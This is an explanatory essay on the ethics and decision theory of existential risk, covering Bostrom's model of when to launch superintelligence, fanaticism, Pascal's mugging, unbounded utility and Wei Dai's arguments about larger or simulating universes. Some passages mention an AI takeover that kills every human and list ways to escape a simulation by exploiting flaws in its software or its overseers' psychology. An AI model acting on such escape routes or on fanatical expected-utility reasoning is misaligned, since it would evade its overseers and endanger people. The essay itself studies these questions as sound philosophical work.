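Bostrom's 2026 paper applies this trade-off to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without it. A successful launch would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If an immediate launch would kill everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy when:

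(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends on how much superintelligence would extend life. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

In Bostrom's fuller model, safety research gradually makes launching less dangerous, so waiting can help, as it often can for a patient who needs a better surgeon. The table shows how long to wait under his formula, depending on the initial risk and the share of the remaining risk that researchers remove each year.

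| Starting risk | 1% removed a year | 10% removed a year | 50% removed a year | 90% removed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Very slow progress often makes waiting pointless, because people die of other causes while the risk hardly falls. The formula amounts to launching once the risk has dropped to:

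(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. With 10 per cent of the risk removed each year, r is about 0.105, and in the model the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19 per cent. With 1 per cent removed each year, the best time is when it has fallen to 69 per cent.

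Discounting future years of life usually lengthens the wait, since it reduces the value of the centuries gained much more than it reduces the harm of dying soon. A discount rate of 3 per cent a year adds 0.03 to the denominator of the formula. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, the advice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. Bostrom notes that the effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better than life now, because an impatient person also dislikes waiting for the improvement.

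Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and allowing for this caution lengthens the wait somewhat. He adds that safety research may go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. He therefore often favours rapid progress towards the capability, followed by a pause of months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

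He doesn't present this as his final view. The paper leaves the impersonal perspective for later work and states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a reply to readers, he wrote that the person-affecting stance might be one component of a more plausible view, but that he would not argue it is correct.

### Criticism of the case for acceleration

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls that limitation a "deniability clause", which he thinks lets Bostrom publish what amounts to a case for rushing ahead, then disown it when challenged. Häggström argues that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to study first, since a misaligned superintelligence could arrive before he studies the other half. Bostrom responds that philosophers routinely work out what follows from one moral position at a time, and that he did so for the impersonal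 view in 2003. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it does not fully answer Häggström's worry that policymakers will adopt the conclusion without the assumption behind it.

Häggström also objects that the model includes almost nothing that people want except more and better years for themselves. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. Häggström answers that this leaves out generations not yet born, whom he also cares about. Bostrom has replied elsewhere that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. But people can care less about the future than the present and still care whether humanity survives.

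Even a modest concern for the future makes a large difference to Bostrom's results. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely could wait about 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be about 6 per cent instead of 19 per cent.

The model also adds up years of life without regard to who gets them. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of death could stand for the fraction of the population expected to die. On that reading, a launch that killed 97 per cent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each would pass his basic test, because 0.03 × 1,400 is an average of 42 years per person, slightly more than 40. Many people who would accept a risky operation for themselves would reject that exchange. The model also omits outcomes worse than death, such as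 permanent servitude, and including them would lower the acceptable risk.

Häggström also criticises Bostrom for never raising the issue of consent. Patients normally agree to their own surgery, but whoever launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Häggström considers unanimous consent too much to ask, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. A defender of Bostrom might reply that a ban would also be imposed on people who never agreed to it, including those who will die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. This is a reason to ask those people too, but it doesn't justify letting a few developers decide for everyone.

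Some people who welcomed the paper in 2026 go further than Bostrom and reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI altogether. They argue that speculation about what might happen in millions of years is no reason to give almost no weight to the billions of people alive now. They add that most people's behaviour, including having fewer children, suggests they care mainly about those who already exist.

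Their opponents can point out that the benefits of acceleration are speculative too, since nobody has shown that superintelligence would give people 1,400-year lives. There may also be other ways to live longer. Bostrom acknowledges that an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence would make a longer wait worthwhile, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is, so his main results may overstate how much people would lose by waiting. The model also leaves out concern for the next few generations, whoever they turn out to be, which is a reason to wait if the risk of extinction is high, even for someone who doesn't consider the distant future.

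*Beyond Existential Risk* observes that an AI takeover that killed every human would not end the civilisation humans had started, because the AIs would carry it on. The galaxies might not go to waste as they would after an asteroid impact. This is another weak point in the longtermist argument, because a longtermist who opposes acceleration must argue that those AIs would use the galaxies much worse than humans and their chosen successors would. If the AIs created nearly as much value, killing everyone alive would still be a terrible wrong, but most of the astronomical loss would disappear.

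## How remote outcomes take over expected utility

When Bostrom compares safety with speed, both affect the same distant future, so its size cancels out. The size matters when an agent has to weigh that future against people nearby. Suppose option A does n units more good nearby than option B, while B makes a distant outcome worth V more likely by an amount Δ. B has the higher expected utility when:

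Δ × V > n, which is the same as Δ > n/V

So the far part of the sum determines the choice when the probability is above n/V. If V becomes ten times larger, this threshold falls to a tenth of its value.

Suppose A saves ten lives for certain, and B raises by 10⁻³⁰ the chance of a future with 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom estimated that computers in our supercluster could support that many lives per century. A fair coin has roughly a 10⁻³⁰ chance of landing heads a hundred times in a row. Yet B is worth 10⁻³⁰ × 10³⁸, or 10⁸ expected lives, ten million times as many as A saves. The threshold n/V is 10⁻³⁷, so B would still have the higher expected value if its true probability were a million times smaller.

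Option A may have distant effects too. If saving those ten people changed the chance of the vast future by only 10⁻³⁶, that change would be worth a hundred lives, ten times as many as A saves directly. The lives saved directly settle the choice only if the options' effects on that chance differ by less than 10⁻³⁷, and nobody can estimate probabilities that finely. An agent that maximised expected utility in this way would have to choose even between two local hospitals by guessing whose patients were more likely to help civilisation last.

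Similar figures appear in real arguments. In 2013 Bostrom gave only a 1 per cent chance to an estimate that future civilisation could support 10⁵² lives, and still concluded that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ lives. (His inputs give 10³⁰.) Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, observes that by this reasoning we should give up enormous amounts of good in the present for a long shot, even if its chance of success is around 10⁻³⁰. He thinks this may trouble even hardened utilitarians. His own intuition is that taking the long shot is rationally permissible but not required.

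### Fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) formally defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that getting V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

If value has no upper limit, expected utility can favor a gamble over any certain good, however small the gamble's chance of success. A chance ε of a prize worth V has expected value εV, so it beats a certain good worth v whenever V is greater than v/ε. If every good life adds one unit of value, however many lives there are already, a large enough population will always exceed v/ε. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance needs a prize of just over 10²¹ lives to outweigh saving a billion lives for certain. If value could never exceed some maximum M, the gamble's expected value could never exceed εM,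 and any certain good worth more than εM would beat it.

The average view, like the total view, is fanatical when combined with expected value. It rules out Bostrom's method of summing value across lives, but Wilkinson points out that a single blissful life could last long enough to raise the average to any level.

The same reasoning applies to harm. If badness has no limit, an agent that maximises expected utility will accept any certain finite loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome. An agent with an uncapped penalty for side effects would behave this way if it thought its actions might disturb enough of the universe.

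### A chain of small trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that rejecting fanaticism, which is most people's first reaction, has unwelcome consequences even for someone who isn't committed to expected utility. In its main example, a person on her deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1 per cent.

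| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.00005 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them she has exchanged a certain year for almost certain death that night.

She could accept that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. She could instead refuse one of the trades, which they call timidity. At some point she would then turn down any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a slight drop in its probability. Or she could hold that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first. Her preferences would then be intransitive, as when someone prefers B to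 A and C to B but not C to A.

Every theory must be timid, be reckless, or deny that betterness is transitive. If a theory is not timid, a large enough prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability, so a finite chain of improvements leads from a certain prize to a larger one with any probability above zero, however small. If betterness is also transitive, the end of the chain is better than the beginning, so the theory is reckless.

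Beckstead and Thomas find timidity hard to accept even when the prize is unlikely from the start. Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid theory might hold that no number of lives could make up for reducing that chance to 9.9 per cent. In a second raffle with the same chance of winning, a winning ticket saves 10,000 people 99 per cent of the time and 999 otherwise. This seems much better, because a win almost certainly saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. Each further change multiplies the main prize by ten and takes one more life from the rare bad result. After a thousand changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves no one. If each change is an improvement and betterness is transitive, this last raffle is better than the first, and the timid theory is wrong.

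Someone who thinks value has a ceiling will reply that one of the rounds was not an improvement. Once the main prize is close to the ceiling, multiplying it by ten adds almost nothing. This view is consistent, but it implies that saving ten times as many people can matter less than a one-in-a-thousand chance that one more person dies. Timid theories like this one can also make the best choice depend on how much good exists in galaxies we can't affect.

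Recklessness has problems too. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, but any prize she wins is finite. Whatever she wins, she would rather have a new ticket for the same gamble, even though her original ticket was just as good before the draw. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory, even one that doesn't use expected utility, implies that some gambles are better than every prize they could yield, provided that the theory counts one option as at least as good as another whenever it turns out at least as well in every case.

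A reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. If she would give up a certain century of life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite lifespan, she would surely give it up for the same chance of living forever. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible, and who must choose between building a utopia and researching ways to achieve infinite value. If they were reckless, they would probably spend almost everything on the research, even as their hopes of success shrank. Recklessness would also change our reasons for ordinary choices. The main reason not to smoke could be that smoking makes a person less likely to live until someone discovers how to give her infinite value, and lung cancer could be a minor consideration.

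### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the fanatical conclusion. In his central example, Dyson's Wager, a donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One distributes bednets and will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other researches computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that the donation will make the research succeed and that the computers will then support infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson argues that funding the research is better even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰, and that it would still be better if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

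Wilkinson does not trust the intuition against letting tiny probabilities of huge payoffs decide a choice, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than a risk-free one. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. These findings show that people wrongly treat one in a hundred as zero, but they are much weaker evidence that people are wrong to treat one in 10¹⁰⁰ that way. Wilkinson also notes that people often overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind.

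The philosopher Bradley Monton raises another objection. One argument for maximising expected value is that it works out well over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough for a one-in-a-trillion gamble to succeed. Wilkinson replies that this may be a good reason not to take such gambles for one's own benefit, but that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if all of them take long shots, some will succeed.

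That argument works for moderately small probabilities but fails for those in Dyson's Wager. Even if each of the 10⁴⁸ minds that the affectable universe might hold at one time took a separate gamble with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of winning, the chance of even one win would be about 10⁻⁵². Wilkinson considers it plausible that the world contains infinitely many decision-makers. That would restore the argument, but make it depend on a claim about cosmology that his opponents need not accept.

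Nicholas Smith objects that people with limited time cannot calculate probabilities to unlimited precision, so any reasonable rule must let them treat sufficiently small ones as zero. Wilkinson replies that this rule would also need a margin of error. Someone allowed to ignore probabilities below ε would then be allowed to ignore those below 2ε, 3ε, and so on up to all probabilities.

Wilkinson's positive case includes the chain of small trades, but he concedes that some readers will find it easier to reject one of the trades than to accept fanaticism. He therefore adds a dilemma about scale. Suppose scale independence holds: if one gamble is better than another, it remains better when we multiply all the prizes in both by the same number. If fanaticism is false, then for some certain good and some probability, no prize is large enough to make the gamble better. By scale independence, the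 same is true at that probability for every certain good, whether it is one life or a billion. But at higher probabilities some prizes are large enough. Somewhere in between there must be a cut-off where a minute drop in probability takes us from gambles that a big enough prize could justify to gambles that no prize could justify, a sensitivity Wilkinson finds absurd.

Scale independence is open to doubt. A person may reasonably accept a risk with her pocket money that she would refuse with her life savings, and she could take the same attitude towards risks to whole populations. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) continued the dispute in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, which appeared in *Ethics*, the journal that published Wilkinson's paper. Wilkinson also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt, change how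 they rank their options.

Kowalczyk's argument in *Saving Fanaticism* does not depend on a long chain or on prizes that keep growing. A volcano threatens two islands, one with a single inhabitant and one with four. A rescue boat is certain to reach the small island if it goes there, but has a 1/3 chance of reaching the large one, and it cannot try both. Suppose first that the captain has no idea who is on which island, so each of the five people is equally likely to be the one who is alone. If the boat heads for the small island, each person has a 1/5 chance of rescue. If it heads for the large island, each person has a 4/5 chance of being there and, if there, a 1/3 chance of rescue, which gives an overall chance of 4/15. Heading for the large island therefore gives everyone a better chance of rescue.

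Now suppose the captain knows who is where. The number of people saved in calm or stormy weather is the same as before, though they may be different people. If it doesn't matter morally who is saved, the large island is still the better choice. The argument works for any numbers. With n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching the large one, everyone's chances are better with the large island whenever p × m is greater than n. However small p is, a large enough m makes this true.

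This argument is harder to resist than the chain of trades because no individual has to exchange a likely benefit for an unlikely one. Even someone who normally ignores tiny probabilities would prefer a higher chance of rescue to a lower one. But Kowalczyk limits the conclusion to rescuing people who are already in danger. Bostrom's estimate is of people who will never exist if civilisation ends, and proponents of the total view and of person-affecting views disagree about whether failing to create a life is like failing to save one. The argument therefore supports fanaticism about saving lives but doesn't settle whether the same holds for astronomical waste.

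Kowalczyk also explains why we might hesitate over particular long shots even if fanaticism is true. Suppose a reliable expert reports that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 expected lives. With a margin of error of just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 expected lives, so a rational person should be unsure whether donating is better than saving one life for certain. This justifies doubt in close cases, but much less so when the stakes are astronomical. In the example with 10³⁸ lives, saving the ten people would be the better choice only if the estimated probability were more than ten million times too high.

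### Giving fanaticism some credence

Someone who merely suspects that value has no ceiling may end up reckless too. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that a person is unsure which moral theory is true and handles this doubt as she would handle doubt about the weather, by maximising expected utility. They also assume that she prefers one option to another if every theory she takes seriously ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her overall utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

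u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

where every weight α is above zero. If even one of the theories places no limit on utility, the sum has no limit either, and she must be reckless, however little credence she gives that theory.

Writers on moral uncertainty use "fanaticism" for a broader version of this problem, in which a theory that an agent thinks very unlikely determines its choices because the stakes are enormous under that theory. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that can either save a person it has found in one room or break into another room, where there is a 50 per cent chance of finding four people. The robot has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory, which favours the second room, scoring it at −1 and the first at −2. It has 1 per cent credence in a duty-based theory, which forbids abandoning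 someone in plain danger and so scores the first room at −1,000 and the second at −10,000. The weighted totals are about −12 for the first room and −101 for the second, so the robot chooses the first room, as the duty-based theory recommends, even though it considers that theory almost certainly false.

Szabo and colleagues suggest ranking actions by the weighted median of the theories' scores instead of the average. In this example, the robot would then follow the utilitarian theory. But it would ignore the duty-based theory even if the stakes on that theory were a million times higher. Beckstead and Thomas mention another option, acting on whichever theory one finds most credible, which has the same drawback.

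### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known illustration in a 2007 blog post. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he is refused. The arrows are a notation for extremely large numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes. With four arrows, the number is far larger still. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but an agent that adds up lives must pay unless it gives the threat a probability of less than about one in 3↑↑↑↑3.

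Yudkowsky worried that a well-designed reasoner might not give the threat so low a probability. Under a standard formal proposal for reasoning from evidence, a hypothesis's initial probability halves with each extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it, so simpler hypotheses start out more probable. A short program can define 3↑↑↑↑3, so using that number lowers the threat's probability only modestly. The stranger can increase the number of victims far faster than the rule reduces the probability.

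In Bostrom's version, published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger reward. Pascal thinks this extremely unlikely. The mugger asks how unlikely, then raises the reward until giving up the wallet has the higher expected utility. Pascal has no limit on his utility and always maximises its expectation, so he hands over the wallet. The reward is finite, unlike the infinite heavenly reward in Pascal's original wager. Bostrom's version requires only that Pascal's confidence in the promise falls more slowly than the reward rises, and it needs no theory of how simplicity affects probability.

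One response is that the probability should fall at least as fast as the stakes grow. Few people can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others, so perhaps the more lives someone claims are at stake, the less likely the choice is to affect them all. Rationalist writers call this a leverage penalty. Paul Christiano doubts that it solves the general problem. In the discussion under Christiano (2022), *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, he argues that if one choice could affect 3↑↑↑3 people, there could also be 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations making similar choices about their sandwiches. The stakes of ordinary decisions would then be just as vast, without anyone holding a special position.

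Bostrom's 2003 argument for reducing existential risk does not require a tiny probability, although critics sometimes describe his case as a Pascal's mugging. He compares delay with a one-percentage-point change in the chance that civilisation survives. If humanity could achieve such a change by working together, someone who rejected fanaticism could still consider it well worth the effort. If a million people jointly reduced the risk by one percentage point, each would contribute an average reduction of one in a hundred million, which is small but vastly greater than 10⁻³⁰. His 2013 claim about a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is different, because it would give enormous value to almost any action that might help. A person can therefore support substantial efforts to prevent extinction without being guided by such minute probabilities.

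### When the sum has no answer

Pascal can calculate which action has the highest expected utility, but Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that some idealised agents cannot. De Blanc's agent gives a probability above zero to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations so far, and its utility function is computable and has no upper limit. The expected utility of every action is then undefined.

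The reason is easiest to see with the rule that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. A reader's comment under Christiano's post outlines a construction much like this one:

1. For any whole number n, one can write a program that searches through possible outcomes until it finds one with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. It always finds one, because utility has no limit.
2. The program is short. Most of it is the same for every n, and specifying n takes few enough bits that the probability need not fall faster than about 1/n², apart from a constant factor.
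3. The contribution of each such hypothesis to expected utility is its probability times its payoff, or about 2ⁿ/n². This is about 10 when n is 10, about 10²⁶ when n is 100, and about 10²⁹⁵ when n is 1,000.
4. The contributions keep growing, so their sum never settles on a finite value. If outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad, equally large negative terms appear, and the total has no meaningful value, not even infinity.

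More evidence does not stop remote outcomes from dominating expected utility, because for each hypothesis about what an untried action will do, another fits every observation so far and predicts a far larger payoff. Penalizing complex hypotheses more steeply doesn't help either. De Blanc's proof applies whenever some computable formula sets a minimum probability for each hypothesis, because the outputs of short programs eventually outgrow any computable formula. To avoid the problem, the agent must either have bounded utility or make an outcome's probability fall quickly enough as its utility rises, regardless of the length of the program that produces the outcome.

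The theorem describes an agent with unlimited computing power that considers every program, which no person or machine does. But limited computing power is not a reason to ignore the extreme hypotheses. A real agent that considers only a few of them will get a definite answer, but that answer may change completely when it thinks of another.

Christiano shows that the problem arises without simplicity rules or even a utility function. He assumes only that an agent has preferences between gambles, and that there is an endless series of prizes in which the agent always prefers a 1/2 chance of the next prize to the certainty of the current one. His argument uses a lottery with a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of the first prize, a 1/8 chance of the second, and so on. The agent would improve this lottery by replacing every result with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up, with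 the first prize counting as the next one up from nothing. But the new chance of nothing is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, the new chance of the first prize is half of 1/2, or 1/4, and the other chances are also unchanged. The improved lottery is therefore the same as the original, so the agent must prefer that lottery to itself.

The contradiction is starker if outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a lottery's outcomes alternate between gains and losses, starting with a gain, and each is half as likely as the one before but more than twice as large. If we pair each gain with the larger loss that follows, every pair is bad on balance, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. If we instead set the first gain aside and pair each loss with the larger gain that follows, the first gain and every pair are good, so the lottery seems better than nothing.

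Christiano considers limiting utility the easiest solution, but he points out that people who care without limit cannot simply decide to stop caring that way. They could give up the principle that improving every part of a gamble improves the whole. He found this drastic but later became somewhat more sympathetic to it. He thinks the most appealing option for them is to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

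Several readers preferred to allow only gambles with finitely many possible results. This would avoid the contradictions, because the proofs combine infinitely many results. One reader suggested that physics might guarantee this limit, because a finite region of space and time can hold only a finite amount of information. However, an agent would have to be completely certain of that physics, since any doubt would bring back larger possibilities.

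The same difficulty affects Kowalczyk's argument for fanaticism. In one example, an endless row of people is in danger. One plan has a 1/3 chance of saving only the first person, a 2/9 chance of saving the first two, a 4/27 chance of saving the first four, and so on. The other plan saves the same numbers with the same probabilities, but in each case it saves people further along the row. The first plan is certain to save the first person and gives everyone else twice the chance that the second does, so it seems better. Yet if it doesn't matter who is saved, the plans are equally good. Kowalczyk's premises therefore contradict one another when infinitely many people might be affected.

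Jeffrey Russell, discussing earlier arguments for fanaticism, suggests that because such principles have to be restricted, the ideas behind them may be flawed. Kowalczyk replies that "better" may have no single meaning in infinite cases, just as there are several reasonable ways to compare the sizes of infinite collections. If every acceptable meaning agrees about finite rescues, fanaticism would still be true of those. This would preserve the conclusion about islands and boats, but it would not settle how an agent should choose when it cannot rule out an infinite number of people.

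Christiano argues that our actual uncertainty already resembles the St Petersburg gamble, at least for quantities such as the expected number of happy people. Bostrom's estimate stays finite because it counts only the stars in one region of space. But if an agent adds up lives without limit and takes seriously every possibility about how many there could be, its sum may not converge.

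## Outcomes no one can observe, larger universes and simulations

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a reason in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) for an agent to count outcomes it can never observe, even though leaving them out would shrink the remote part of its sum. He imagines launching a spaceship at nearly the speed of light to found a colony in a faraway supercluster. By the time it arrives, the universe's expansion will have accelerated so much that the colonists can never send a message back. He asks whether the colony would still be worth the effort, purely for the sake of the people who would live there happily. If we say no because we will never hear from them, we seem to be treating the ship as though it stopped existing on the way.

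Yudkowsky separates two kinds of belief about things we can't see. We have strong evidence for general physical laws, and those laws imply that the ship still exists after we lose contact with it. He calls this belief in the implied invisible. Someone who thinks the ship vanishes needs an extra law about things that have passed out of reach, and has no evidence for it. He calls this belief in the additional invisible, and suggests leaving such claims at their prior probability. He admits that exotic cases cause trouble in theory, such as a version of Pascal's mugging with no mugger, in which demons will torture 3↑↑↑3 people somewhere we can never check if anyone says "Niblick".

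One reader replied that someone who believes nothing exists beyond our reach will have exactly the same experiences as someone who disagrees, so arguing is pointless. In a later post, *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky accepts that the ship survives but that no one can test this. The two beliefs still lead to different decisions, because only a person who thinks the ship survives has an altruistic reason to pay for it.

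Whether distant people exist is a separate question from whether they matter. Another reader imagined a sealed box that tortures someone for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. Nobody outside would observe the torture, but he thought it very bad, as most people would. If that suffering matters even though no one can observe it, it is hard to see why the colonists' happiness would not matter too.

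An agent's utility function determines whether it cares about outcomes it can't observe. One kind of agent assigns utility only to its own observations, U(o₁, o₂, …, oₙ). Another assigns utility to the state of the world, U(w), including parts it will never see. Suppose launching the ship lowers either agent's utility by 1 and has an even chance of founding a colony that the second agent values at 1,000. The second agent values the launch at 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499. The first values it at −1, because its later observations will be the same whether the colony thrives or fails.

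Scoring only observations removes unobservable outcomes from the sum, but it has serious drawbacks. The agent would have no reason to open the sealed box, and would be as satisfied with a convincing forgery of good news as with real good news. It could also still fall for a mugger who promised it an enormous number of pleasant observations.

### How larger universes enlarge the sum

An agent that cares about the world itself must consider how big the world might be. As in Pascal's mugging, a preference for simple theories does little to limit the possible size. Yudkowsky points out that the same laws can describe one galaxy or a billion, so the hypothesis that the universe is vastly larger than it looks may be only slightly less probable than its rivals.

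*Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* discusses Alan Dawrst's argument that there is a small but real chance that someone will create infinitely many universes in a laboratory. Dawrst expects that many of the creatures in them would live short lives with more pain than happiness, so he considers the prospect infinitely bad, though an optimist about those lives would consider it infinitely good. Either way, someone who adds up welfare without limit would have to put preventing or creating these universes before every other cause.

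Ignoring infinity does not solve this, since a finite number of universes as large as 3↑↑↑3 would have the same effect. We also can't assume that the good and bad possibilities cancel out, because physics restricts which universes could arise, and the balance of happiness and suffering in our own universe is some evidence about the rest.

### Trading influence between universes

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, argued in 2014 that these larger possibilities might be a reason to care less about astronomical waste in our universe. By his account, physicists' best guess is that our universe can support only about 10¹²⁰ computing operations before computation becomes impossible. That is far more than the roughly 3 × 10⁷¹ that Bostrom's supercluster of computers would perform in a billion years, but negligible compared with 3↑↑↑3.

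Dai imagines two people at a time when a small universe and a large one seemed equally likely. Tom is a total utilitarian who hardly discounts the future, and Eve is an egoist who wants money soon. They agree that if the universe turns out to be small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If it turns out to be large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom loses that much on average, but he values money for the good it can do, so the deal benefits him if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe as in the small one. He expects the ratio to be immensely greater. They then learn that the universe is small, so Tom owes Eve the $1 million.

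Few people are entirely like Tom or Eve. Dai applies the story to someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, using the moral parliament, a model that Bostrom (2009) described in a blog post about his work with Toby Ord. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability that the person gives it. If she gives total utilitarianism a probability of 30 per cent, it has 30 delegates out of 100. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide.

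The parliament seems to offer some protection against fanaticism about moral theories, because a theory gets no extra seats for implying that the stakes are enormous. But the rules matter a great deal, and Bostrom offered the model only as a metaphor that left much open. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour a system that gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call the parliamentary approach extremely underspecified so far and use bargaining theory to make it more precise.

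Once delegates can bargain, they can make the same deal as Tom and Eve. Those who care about astronomical waste would give up votes in small universes in exchange for votes in large ones. If they had made this deal while unlimited computation still seemed possible, delegates who care little about astronomical waste would now control the parliament in our universe.

No such trade took place. But under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it was in, much as Tom would honour a deal he wished he had made. Dai asked whether we should therefore act as though the delegates had traded, but he did not claim that we should. He still seemed to care about waste in our universe, and he doubted both the theory and our understanding of how it applies to humans.

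Readers suggested several ways to avoid Dai's conclusion. One argued that a philanthropist who learns that the universe is small should shift some money towards present needs anyway, because the long-term opportunities are less valuable, and that this requires no imaginary deals. This is sensible, but it justifies a smaller shift than Dai's argument does. A total utilitarian who learns that the limit is 10¹²⁰ operations will still think the far future matters more than anything nearby, and only the trade would leave her theory with almost no influence. The same reader doubted that people could keep their side of the bargain in a large universe, because huge personal sacrifices might leave them too worn out to do useful work.

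Another objection was that the parliament handles decisions over time poorly. If it starts over for each decision, it can't make deals that span several of them. If it settles every future decision at once, it must allow for all the ways the person might later change her mind about ethics, which makes it very hard to use. Dai agreed that his argument was a reason to doubt the parliament, but he thought it was a problem for other approaches too. Without trade, a person may choose one option when every theory she takes seriously ranks another at least as high.

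The argument also has no stopping point. If a universe with 3↑↑↑3 operations were real, the same delegates would have wanted to trade their votes there for votes in one with 3↑↑↑↑3. If there is no largest possible universe, they would be willing to give up influence in every universe they might inhabit. They resemble the player in the St Petersburg gamble, who would rather have a new ticket than any prize she wins. This suggests that the trouble comes from letting value grow without limit as well as from the parliament's rules.

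In a 2019 discussion, *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Dai called his question a central open problem for the parliament and for moral uncertainty in general. He was surprised that philosophers had written so little about it.

### Influence over richer universes

Dai's sequel, *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), is for total utilitarians who reject the trade. He suggests that they look for ways to do more good than filling this universe with worthwhile lives would. For example, our universe might be a simulation running inside a much richer one, and our descendants might be able to affect what happens there.

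He considers this likely if every mathematical structure exists as its own universe, an idea associated with the physicist Max Tegmark. Some of those universes would have far more computing power than ours, and many would contain simulations of us. This differs from Bostrom's simulation argument, which is about advanced civilisations simulating their own ancestors in universes like ours.

Dai lists four ways our descendants might get out of a simulation. They could exploit a flaw in the hardware or software that runs it, or a flaw in the psychology of whoever is in charge. The simulators could also let them out for moral reasons, or for some other purpose, such as having someone to talk to or play with.

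We might also influence a richer universe without being inside a simulation. Some universes might contain a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can do for every program. If someone there used it to answer a question that depended on our decisions, those decisions would affect what happened next in that universe. Superintelligent beings might also be able to work out what we will decide without simulating us step by step.

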